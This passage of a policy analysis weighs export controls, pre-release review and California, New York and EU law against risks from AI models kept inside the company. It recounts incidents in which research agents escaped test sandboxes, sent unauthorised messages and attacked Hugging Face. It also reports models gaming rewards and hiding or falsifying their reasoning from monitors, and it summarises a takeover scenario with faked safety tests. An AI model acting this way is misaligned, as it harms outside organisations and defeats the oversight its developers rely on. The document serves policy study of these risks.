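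A court could have settled at least part of the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026), arguing that it exceeded the government's powers under the 2018 Act. A week later, the Commerce Department lifted the controls. The outcome of the suit is unclear, and courts often dismiss challenges to orders that are no longer in effect. The legality of such letters may therefore remain unsettled until the department sends another one.

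### What export controls can limit

If the June letter was lawful, the government can decide which foreign nationals may work with a model, even one the developer never intends to release. Excluding some of them reduces the number of insiders who could misuse the model or copy its weights. But nationality is a crude guide to who is dangerous, because a foreign government can also recruit an American. Vetting everyone who handles the weights would address the risk more directly.

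A licence requirement does little to deter a thief, who is already breaking the law. But the government can use one to require developers to protect their weights better, which would make theft harder. BIS took this approach to data centres in the 2025 rule, which offered special authorisations to operators that met security and other conditions. It could attach similar conditions to a licence for a model. Controls on chips also make theft less rewarding, because someone who steals a frontier model needs a lot of advanced hardware to run many copies of it.

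Chip controls mainly affect who can train a frontier model. BIS has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but for several years Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres in other countries, and chip imports into Malaysia, Singapore and some of their neighbours rose sharply. The November rule is meant to close this gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is low. WilmerHale points out that under the 2025 rule companies could have exported more than twice as much without a licence, as a low-volume order.

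One part of the November rule comes close to regulating use. If a data centre abroad already has the chips and later begins to serve a Chinese developer above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. But the licence requirement depends on where the customer is headquartered, not on how it trains its model. A data centre in Europe could therefore need a licence to host a careful training run by a Chinese company but not, under this provision, a reckless one by an American company.

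It is also hard to say how well chip controls work. Their strictness depends on how many licences the government grants. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then. US government evaluators judged one leading Chinese model to be about eight months behind the frontier in May and another, in July, to be comparable to an American model about six months older. The controls may well account for part of that gap, but these comparisons cannot show how much. A delay of several months also only postpones when a Chinese developer faces the same containment problems.

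The developers in the known incidents of 2026 were all American. Chip controls are meant to keep computing power away from their foreign competitors. The controls may make these companies somewhat safer if a larger lead gives them time to be careful. But a company can also use its lead to build the next model sooner, and export law doesn't prevent that.

### What would have changed in July 2026?

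The June letter named only Anthropic's models. If the Commerce Department had sent OpenAI the same letter about Internal Model 1 in early May, before the first unauthorised message, OpenAI would have had to take its foreign employees off the project or get a licence for them. The model had no customers to cut off. OpenAI's American staff could still have run the same training, with the same impossible tasks and the same gaps in the sandbox. In July they could still have started the ExploitGym test with the monitors off, as OpenAI did.

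The letter might have delayed the work by leaving the project short of people, but it might also have removed some of the staff who noticed warning signs in May and June. OpenAI has not published staff nationalities, so it is impossible to say which effect would have been larger. In either case, the letter would not have closed the agents' route to the internet.

In late June, Gold reports, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT‑5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. The request covered customers' access to the model, not OpenAI's own use of it. A couple of weeks later, GPT‑5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face from inside OpenAI.

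In June, the government worked closely with Anthropic for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to a statement by Lutnick that Gold quotes. Anthropic's models had first intruded into other organisations weeks earlier, but the review did not uncover the intrusions. It had started from a jailbreak, a weakness that customers can exploit, and officials had no particular reason to ask what the models had done in Anthropic's own tests. Even a close government review can miss an internal incident if officials are deciding whether the public should have the model.

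### Could a model's own escape count as an export?

If an employee sent a model's weights from a server in California to one in another country, the law would treat the transfer as an export. It is an open legal question whether the same is true when an AI agent copies its own weights there without permission.

One difficulty is identifying the exporter. A model is not a legal person, so the government would have to argue that the developer made the transfer by running the agent. The developer could reply that it had tried to prevent the transfer and was a victim, as it would be if someone had stolen the file. The government would have a stronger case if the developer had seen the agent probing its network and let it continue. The government would also have to show that the transfer needed a licence. BIS has removed its specific control on weights, so this could depend on whether the developer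 had received an is-informed letter about that model or whether some other rule applied.

The conduct in July 2026 is even harder to fit into export law, because OpenAI's agents sent commands to other companies' computers and are not known to have sent any weights. The June letter relied on the theory that an export occurs when a foreign person gains access to a model, and the Remote Access Security Act defines remote access in a similar way, according to Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025). In July, however, the model gained access to Hugging Face's system. Hoefer asks whether the export in the Anthropic case was the weights, the act of running the model or the capability itself. Only the broadest answer, the capability itself, would give the government much of an argument that the July conduct involved an export.

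If a court decided that a model's escape was an export, developers would have a reason to invest in better isolation, because they could face penalties if a model escaped. They would still have to work out for themselves what isolation was good enough, and any penalty would come after the escape.

### The case for using them anyway

Speed is the best argument for export controls. The letter arrived on a Friday evening, and Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling the models. By contrast, the Remote Access Security Act was introduced in the House in April 2025 and was still not law in late 2026. If officials learn that a model is dangerous, they may not have time to wait for Congress to pass a law or for an agency to write a rule. Reddie shows that export law is poorly suited to a service whose weights never leave the country, but in an emergency it can still be better than having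 no power to act.

The letter also gave the government leverage. Anthropic had refused to pause its release when officials asked. After the order, it worked with them on the risks, and Fable 5 returned with additional safeguards. When Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos 5, he wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. Without the order, Anthropic might have adopted these safeguards later or not at all.

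It is less clear how much this improved safety. Gold describes the risks that Anthropic and the government worked on as undisclosed, so outsiders cannot judge whether the measures addressed anything beyond customer access. Anthropic had called the jailbreak simple and said other public models had similar weaknesses. If that is right, attackers could get most of what the shutdown denied them elsewhere, while customers such as Legion lost access for almost three weeks.

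Hoefer distinguishes between restricting a model because it adds to what an attacker could already do with other models and restricting it because it has a dangerous ability, whatever else is available. Hoefer sees a serious case for both, since the first approach avoids pointless restrictions and the second avoids acting too late. The Commerce Department has not said publicly which it used in June, so developers cannot know what would prompt another letter. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could fix this by identifying the technical features that concern it and publishing a control based on them. That would make export controls more predictable, but a developer would still need a licence only when it transferred the model or gave a foreign person access.

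Deemed export rules could, in practice, extend export controls from the distribution of models to their development, without a new law. If BIS published such a control, a developer would need a licence before its foreign researchers could work on a model that met the criteria, even if it planned to keep the model to itself. BIS could grant the licence on condition that the company isolate its sandboxes, monitor its capability tests and report any escape.

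The approach has serious weaknesses, though. Export law has no standards for which tests to require, how much isolation is enough or when a company must stop, so BIS would have to set them. A court might also find that the conditions exceed what export law allows, particularly since the government's authority over access to models is already in dispute. And a developer could avoid the conditions by staffing the project entirely with Americans, who need no licence.

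## Can staged release and government review before release address them?

Export controls limit who may receive a model, and staged release also limits when. The developer opens the model to a few users first and to more once it has seen how they use it. OpenAI made the practice well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could turn a short prompt into a passable news article. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, came out in November.

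Between the stages, OpenAI and outside researchers looked for misuse, and by November the company had seen no strong evidence of it. Other researchers had trained and published their own copy of the full model in August, so the delay kept the technology from the public for about six months.

OpenAI could not take GPT-2 back once people had downloaded it. Most American frontier developers now keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access. They can start with a few customers, monitor how those customers use the model and cut off anyone who misuses it, which makes staged release more useful than it was for GPT-2 in 2019.

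### Partner access in 2026

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026 so that they could strengthen their defences before wider release, CBS News reports in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Restricting access reduces the risk that attackers will exploit software weaknesses before anyone has repaired them.

The government influenced which organisations got early access to new models before it had a settled procedure for doing so. On 26 June, OpenAI announced that it had previewed its GPT-5.6 models to officials and, at their request, would first release them to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" on the way to broader access within weeks, according to Mondaq. The same day, Anthropic confirmed that the government had approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations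 that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

OpenAI restricted functions as well as users when it released GPT-6 Astra in September. It had classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability under its own safety framework. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. This addresses the same danger as a partner list but lets everyone else use the model for other work in the meantime. However, it works only if users can't get past the refusals, and the jailbreak of Fable 5 in June showed how quickly that can happen.

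All these restrictions concern misuse by customers. They do little about theft, insiders or a model that acts outside its task, because the unrestricted version stays on the developer's servers and the developer's staff keep using it.

The one indirect benefit of staged release is that partners with early access to a strong model can find and repair subtle flaws in their software, which leaves fewer ways in for an agent that escapes from a sandbox. This would probably not have helped much in the known intrusions of 2026, because they relied largely on basic techniques and on passwords or other credentials, and early access doesn't stop a software company's customers from choosing weak passwords.

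### The executive order of June 2026

Staged release leaves release decisions to the developer unless the government intervenes, as it did with GPT-5.6. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that created a more regular process for such interventions. It directs agencies to develop classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

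The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing these models. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", whom officials can help the developer choose. The review therefore comes before the first partners get the model, although much of the press, including CBS, describes it as a preview before public release. For a model like Mythos Preview, that could mean a review weeks or months before the general public gets access.

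No developer has to take part, and the order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR. Its managing director Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the cut to 30 days "a minor win for the tech industry" but added that companies still feared the voluntary system would later become mandatory. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, had the opposite complaint. In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he called the order a step in the right direction but said that it "lacks real teeth".

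Outsiders have had little chance to judge how well the reviews work. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finished the framework by early August but had not published it by 10 September. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results, or even disclose whether a company took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive", but outsiders cannot tell what officials asked for or whether the review changed anything.

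Two parts of the order do not depend on release. Developers may ask the government whether a model still "under development" counts as a covered frontier model, which could involve officials months earlier. However, this process would only determine how the model is classified, based on its hacking ability, and would not require a better sandbox. The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. That part is aimed at criminals, but OpenAI did not set out to attack Hugging Face.

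### Two bills that would make review compulsory

Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reports that the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before first releasing them, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations cannot do this because they lack the capacity and security clearances.

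The NSA would have 30 days to review the model, with one possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before deploying the model. If the government did not finish the review in time, the developer could deploy the model anyway. This protects companies from an agency that delays a product indefinitely, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by falling behind. The deadline fits Gottheimer's statement, reported in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, that the bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation".

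The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, an older U.S. Senate bill introduced by the Republican senator Josh Hawley, would give the government broader access through a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a model's code, training data and weights. No one could "deploy" an advanced system without complying, but the bill defines that word as releasing, selling or otherwise giving access to the system "outside the custody of the developer". The ban would therefore not affect a company that used a powerful model only for its own research.

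The bill's fine could apply to systems that stay inside the company, although Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, conclude that the bill has no enforcement mechanism for them. The bill defines a developer to include someone who takes steps to start a training run, and its fine of at least $1 million a day applies to a refusal to participate as well as to a forbidden deployment. A company that refused the department's request for the weights of an internal model would therefore face the fine, provided the model was for use in interstate or foreign commerce. Kwon and Casper leave open whether internal research would meet that condition.

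They argue more convincingly that the department first has to know whom to ask. A company could keep a very capable model to itself for years, in breach of the bill, and the government might find out only from a whistleblower or when the company released it. Users, journalists and competitors notice a product for sale, but there may be no outward sign that an internal model exists.

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill text from the Office of Rep. Trahan, also defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, but it excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. The exclusion is sensible, because without it a developer might have to meet the conditions for release before an outside tester could help it do so. But it also means that sending a model to an outside company for a hacking test would not count as deployment, even though several of the 2026 intrusions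 began in test environments that an outside company had supplied.

### Does a gate at release come too late?

A gate is a check that a developer must pass before taking the next step. To decide whether a model is too good at hacking to release, testers have to let it try to hack something, preferably at full strength and with few safeguards. OpenAI's agents were taking that kind of test when they broke into Hugging Face. A law that demands strong evidence before release could lead to more of these tests, and an escape during one of them would harm outsiders before the gate had blocked any release.

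Neither staged release nor government review before release would have applied to Internal Model 1, because OpenAI did not intend to release it. OpenAI did plan to release GPT‑5.6 Sol, and the government had seen a preview of the GPT‑5.6 models before the attack. The preview led OpenAI to give customers access more slowly, but it did not stop the company from running Sol with reduced safeguards in July.

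Part of the problem is what reviewers look for. Under the American AI Security Act, they assess what a model could help people do. An NSA analyst could correctly report that a model is excellent at breaking into servers without checking whether the developer's test network is connected to the internet. Hawley's bill addresses this better because it covers loss-of-control scenarios and asks the Energy Department to recommend ways to contain the systems it tests. But the bill only prohibits noncompliant developers from deploying their systems outside the company.

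Kwon and Casper think such gaps come from ordinary product regulation, which assumes that a company finishes developing a product before selling it. An internal model can move from experiments into daily work without a clear moment of deployment, and its developer may keep changing it. Officials who examined a version in January might know little about the one employees were using in March.

Capability tests would be dangerous even without release gates. Developers ran these tests in 2026 when no federal law made release depend on them, and they would probably keep running many of them for their own reasons. Some tests might also be safer if the NSA ran them itself on isolated government networks than if they ran in an environment where two companies had misunderstood each other about the internet connection. The June order requires appropriate cybersecurity and insider-risk protections when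 the government gets access to a model, but it does not mention containing the model during tests, so the agencies would have to add that themselves.

### What a gate can still demand

Government review before release can affect internal development and testing if the developer has to submit records from that period. The American AI Security Act requires information about a model's training, safety tests and deployment plans. Reviewers could ask the developer to list every time the model accessed a system it was not supposed to, and refuse to finish the review until the developer answered.

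OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to its first partners on 26 June 2026. If the Act had been in force, a 30-day review before that release would have started on 27 May, about when an internal OpenAI team noticed the agents' unauthorised messages and forbidden internet access. An NSA official who asked about recent containment failures might have learned of this six weeks before the attack. That could have been enough to prevent it, because someone at OpenAI would have had to collect what different teams knew about the message board to answer the government in writing.

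But OpenAI might have had no duty to mention it. The messages began during the training of research models it did not plan to release, and the bill, as MeriTalk describes it, requires information about the model under review. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring a developer to report containment failures anywhere in its systems whenever it submits a model. This would matter because the agents shared an internal service, so a fault that one model found could also affect the tests of another. Release reviews would then give officials some information about models the company kept internal, but only when it submitted another model for release.

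Hawley's bill would let the Energy Department make a more direct request, about Internal Model 1 itself. But in May, probably few people outside OpenAI knew that the model existed.

Developers who expect a review may also behave better before it begins. If a company knows that a bad training record could delay a product by two months, it has a reason to fix faulty tasks early and investigate alerts properly. The evidence for this is thin because compulsory federal reviews do not exist yet. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn to have more time to meet its own safety criteria. That shows a release standard can delay a finished or nearly finished model, at least when the company sets the standard itself. It is less clear whether the standard changed how OpenAI trained or tested the model beforehand.

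An accident, rather than the prospect of inspection, seems to have prompted the reforms that most clearly concern internal work. Exame reports that after Anthropic's models broke into other organisations, the company tightened its rules for evaluations and temporarily suspended some tests that gave models access to the internet.

### Could a longer wait make matters worse?

Some people who worry a great deal about AI think delaying release can itself be harmful. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, published in summer 2026, recommends against delaying release unless the developer also slows its training and internal use. The author worries mainly about a takeover by misaligned AI and an extreme concentration of power among a few people.

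In one scenario, a company uses its best model internally for AI research, and the model helps build a more capable successor. The company releases the successor, which takes over if it is willing and able to. Otherwise the company uses it to build the next model, and the cycle repeats. A safety check at release might come too late, even though the catastrophe would happen after release, because the dangerous model's goals depend on the earlier model that helped build it inside the company. By the last release, the model might be able to pass its safety tests by pretending to be safe, or outmanoeuvre the people who wanted to hold it back. Competitive pressure would also favour releasing such a useful model.

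A gate before release does nothing about the earlier steps in this cycle, and while it holds a model back, the gap between internal and public models grows. The public and most officials then know less about what AI can do and have less time to prepare. Power becomes concentrated in the company with the better model. Outside researchers have to study weaker systems, and everyone else goes without tools that might help society cope, such as those for finding out what is true or reaching agreements. AI Futures Notes doubts that partner access solves this, because a limited programme such as Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shared Mythos Preview, misses most of the benefits of a public release.

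Some evidence supports the claim that outside users learn things a developer misses. A researcher at Amazon found the jailbreak in Fable 5 that led to the June export letter. But customers could not have discovered the message board on OpenAI's internal service, however early the company had released its models. Public use reveals much more about a model's abilities and the weaknesses of its safeguards than about the networks on which the developer trains and tests it.

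The author accepts that delaying release probably does reduce misuse over weeks or months, and may be right for the first models that pose a real risk of catastrophic misuse. Biological weapons are harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but a model can refuse dangerous biology requests without hampering many defenders. Over one to five years, the effect of delay on misuse is unclear, because a delay can end in a sudden jump in what the public can do.

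AI research is a more awkward exception. Once a model is public, rival companies can use it to automate their own research or train their models on its output, which would speed up the whole field and shrink the leader's advantage. The author calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of public release but guesses that the benefits outweigh it, and suggests that developers could block the use of public models for frontier AI research. The last exception is tactical, in that delaying release might be a first step towards delaying development. The author adds that people who support a delay for that reason should admit it, at least to themselves.

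The case against delaying release depends heavily on how dangerous internal AI research becomes, which is still a forecast. *Beware delaying public deployment* illustrates the danger mainly with *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which one model secretly builds a misaligned successor. Its author is "far from confident" that laws that delay release are harmful on balance. The author would prefer that companies publicly release models that can nearly or fully automate AI research before using them for that research, which amounts to a waiting period on internal use.

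A fixed review period need not widen the gap by much. Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to internal use 42 days before it announced the model. If it had submitted the same version to a 30-day review on the first day of internal use, the review would have ended before the announcement. A full 60-day review would have delayed the announcement by 18 days. That is much shorter than the more than four months that Anthropic chose to keep Mythos from the general public, a choice the article criticises. The delay would grow if every substantially modified version needed its own review, because a company that improves its models every few weeks might always have one waiting.

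Restricting functions also widens the gap less than withholding a whole model. Customers can use the public version of Astra for most kinds of work and form a fair idea of its general ability. The gap is then mainly the hacking skills that OpenAI reserves for testers, plus any newer models it has not released.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, reports for Axios that in November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another option under discussion was to keep future frontier models for internal use.

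Mills gives two technical reasons for the alarm. The first is that more capable models find more ways to raise their scores in reinforcement learning by breaking rules. The second is that researchers rely on reading a model's written reasoning to catch this, but her sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. If so, monitors like those OpenAI left off during its ExploitGym tests would be less effective on newer models. Her sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check their accounts against the models.

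Keeping a model inside the company appeals to people with these fears because it prevents customers from misusing the model but still lets the company benefit from it. The benefits can be large. According to Mills, a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years, with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude. Exame reports that the communities behind Lean, a program for checking proofs, say they have verified the proof. A company could also sell specialised products for business or science without releasing the underlying model.

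Anthropic answered Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models. The statement does not commit Anthropic to any specific limit, and a company under public scrutiny has reasons to sound responsible. But the events of July support the claim that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, since Internal Model 1 was internal throughout. If companies kept such models internal, they would also still have to protect powerful systems from thieves and their own staff, and the gap that AI Futures Notes warns about would widen.

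Under the American AI Security Act, a developer that never released its strongest model would not have to submit it to the NSA, while a more cautious competitor that wanted to sell a weaker one might have to wait up to 60 days. The Act could therefore give a company that values a model mainly for research more reason to keep it secret.

Neither company has adopted such a policy for its next generation of models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, a week before Mills's report, and told her that its new safety requirements could slow later releases. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limiting the advance of the most powerful systems until researchers can reliably control them. Exame notes that the proposal does not commit OpenAI or any other company to stop. Unlike a release gate, his limit would apply to a model that the company kept for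 internal use.

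## What do current laws require of models that stay inside the company?

California and New York have laws that mention internal use directly, and the European Union has one that may cover it. California's was signed in September 2025, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both states require large developers to publish how they manage the worst risks, keep to what they have published and report certain accidents to the state. Neither requires a developer to get permission before it trains, tests or uses a model. Illinois followed in 2026 with a law that also requires outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

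### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. It sets the threshold at 10²⁶ computational operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that starts a training run of that size is therefore covered well before the model is ready for release. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

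The law is mainly about "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evade the control of its developer or user, or commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An agent that leaves its sandbox and attacks another company has evaded control and carried out a cyberattack, but the risk is catastrophic under the law only if the harm could reach that scale.

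A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk, and several of the required topics concern models inside the company. The developer must explain how it protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering, by insiders as well as outsiders, and how it assesses and manages the risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards before it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally".

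The developer must then do what the framework describes. Delaney and colleagues point out that there is no minimum standard for the framework. A company that leaves some capability tests unmonitored breaks the law only if it promised to monitor them. Companies that make specific commitments therefore take on more legal risk than those that make vague ones. Publication offsets this a little, because anyone can compare a thin framework with a competitor's, although developers may redact trade secrets and security details.

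The public learns much less about the results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public, according to a California Legislature floor analysis. The law still requires a public report on each new frontier model, but only when the developer releases it, so a company never has to publish one for a model it uses only internally.

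Some secrecy is sensible, because a frank account of a company's security weaknesses would help a thief. Delaney and colleagues would also keep information about insider threats confidential. They think information about models' own misbehaviour is more suitable for a public summary, but California's law doesn't require companies to publish even a summary of it.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These duties cover every frontier developer and every stage of a model's life. The state's reporting form must record whether the incident was associated with internal use.

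Only California's Attorney General can sue over a violation, and the penalty is at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. According to a State Assembly bill analysis, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

The law also protects employees who work on the risk of such incidents. They can go to the Attorney General or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or has broken the law. Large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, with monthly updates on any investigation. This protection is especially valuable for internal models, since employees may be the only people who know what a model has done. It doesn't cover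 contractors, whom the Legislature removed from the bill.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the first version of the state's law in December 2025, and the legislature rewrote it in 2026. The new text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies most of California's definitions word for word. The two states also require nearly identical frameworks. A law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, calls them identical, but only New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic.

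New York's rules on quarterly summaries of internal risk are much like California's. A developer in New York needs the state's agreement to use a different schedule, whereas in California it can set a reasonable one itself. New York can also share the summaries with other government bodies. California's law expressly allows this for incident reports and whistleblowers' reports but has no such provision for the summaries.

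The larger difference is the deadline for reporting incidents. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the section of the state's code that will apply from January, gives a developer 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't delay its report by postponing a formal conclusion. The New York State Senate's announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, presents this deadline as one of the law's main advantages over California's.

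New York also requires registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. The statement need not list the company's models. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will keep the register, at the developers' expense, and can write further rules. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Kwon and Casper note that the Act has no whistleblower protections like California's.

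New York's law applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. This limit weakens the law most for internal models. A company could train a model in Texas, let only its Californian staff use it and argue that the law does not apply. The limit hardly matters for a product sold online, since New Yorkers will use it.

### Does the EU AI Act cover internal use?

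The AI Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is the tool built around it, such as a coding assistant with an interface and access to files. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must assess and reduce those models' risks. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026. Delaney and colleagues note that the Act does not explicitly say whether it covers internal use.

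Kwon and Casper argue that the EU AI Act usually covers internal deployment, drawing on a legal analysis by Matteo Pistillo, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. The Act covers a provider that puts an AI system into service in the EU, and Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system "for own use". On their reading, a developer that sets up a coding agent for its engineers in Dublin has put a system into service, even though the system has no customers.

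The EU AI Act's article on scope mentions general-purpose models only where a provider places them on the market, so it does not by itself apply the Act's model duties to internal use. Kwon and Casper rely on Recital 97, part of the Act's introductory text. Under this recital, a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Internal use nearly always involves building such a system, because staff need to connect the model to tools, files and computing infrastructure before it can do much work. On this reading, the model duties cover most frontier models that a company's staff in the EU use in their work.

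The argument is plausible, but it depends on a recital. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but do not create duties by themselves, so a court could refuse to extend the Act's scope on that basis. Recital 97 also supports the opposite view. It provides that the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue this describes its internal research assistant.

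That defence looks weak for a frontier model like Mythos Preview, though it fits a modest in-house tool better. A model that writes the code for a company's commercial products, or helps train its next model, is arguably essential to what the company sells. The recital also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

Article 2(6), one of two further exemptions for research, excludes systems developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think this covers, for example, a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study it. They argue that it does not cover AI that speeds up commercial model development, and the word "sole" supports them. But one research model can serve both purposes. Internal Model 1 was a research model, yet what OpenAI learned from it could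 still improve later products.

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model is placed on the market or a system is put into service. Kwon and Casper read this as covering only the period before any deployment, including internal deployment, so the exemption would end once staff start using the system for real work. Under this reading, training and testing a model that nobody yet uses would still be exempt, although harm can already occur at that stage. It is also unclear what happens when engineers use one checkpoint while the company trains the next, since the developer could claim that the new checkpoint is still exempt.

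Geography also limits Kwon and Casper's argument, which is about systems that a company deploys internally in the EU. An American developer that keeps an unreleased model away from its European offices has a good argument that it has not put the model into service there.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, is more explicit about internal use. It defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself. Signatories must assess risks throughout a model's lifecycle and guard against insider threats, including models that copy out their own weights or commit sabotage. They must also tell the European AI Office how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But the Code applies only to models that the Act covers, so it cannot settle the dispute about the Act's scope.

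The AI Office may also learn little about an internal model that is in scope. The Code requires a detailed report on a model's capabilities and test results when a company places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for models that stay inside the company, regulators would mainly receive a high-level description of its safety processes and reports of serious incidents. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with their argument from Recital 97, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the detailed report should be due as well. A court that accepted that argument might therefore require more disclosure than they expect.

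### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper published their analysis in January 2026, months before the Hugging Face incident. They found three weaknesses in the EU rules, the two state laws and Senator Hawley's federal bill: unclear scope, assessments that do not keep up with changing systems, and regulators who cannot see which internal models exist.

Much of the uncertainty about the scope of the state laws comes from the word "extensively". A developer's framework must cover the review that takes place before it uses a model extensively within the company, but neither state defines the term. It could refer to the number of users, the amount of computing, or how much the company depends on the model's work. If forty engineers use a new model for two weeks and then the whole company adopts it, the developer can decide for itself which of these steps required a review.

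The laws do not define "internal use". Both definitions of catastrophic risk list development, storage, use and deployment as separate activities, so a developer could argue that training or testing a model is "development" and leave it out of the quarterly summaries on internal use. California's law directs courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes, which might defeat this argument. Until a court rules, the developer decides what to include.

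Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work or lets it reach sensitive infrastructure. This would match the duties more closely to the danger, but regulators would depend on the company's own description of what the system does. A threshold based on the computing power used to run a model would be easier to verify, but it could miss a dangerous model that runs rarely.

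Assessments can miss later changes to an internal model if the company makes them in steps it judges too small to report. The EU Code does somewhat better because it lists events, such as access to additional tools, that should lead to an updated report, but the provider still decides whether a change is material.

The quarterly summaries in California and New York are the most frequent regular reports in any of the four frameworks, but they are still slow compared with events in 2026. If OpenAI had sent one summary in early May and the next in early August, the Hugging Face episode, from the first unauthorised message to the public disclosure, would have fallen between them.

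The lack of visibility, which also weakens Hawley's bill, is harder to fix. New York's register partly solves it by identifying the developers, but it contains no information about their internal models. Both states receive summaries rather than test data or logs, and neither law provides a way to verify them.

There is a case for starting with such light rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as an answer to a dilemma, since acting too early could lock in ineffective policies but waiting could leave society exposed to serious risks. The law therefore lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards while the state collects evidence for later rules. Kwon and Casper also acknowledge that weak coverage of internal use might reflect a deliberate choice of priorities.

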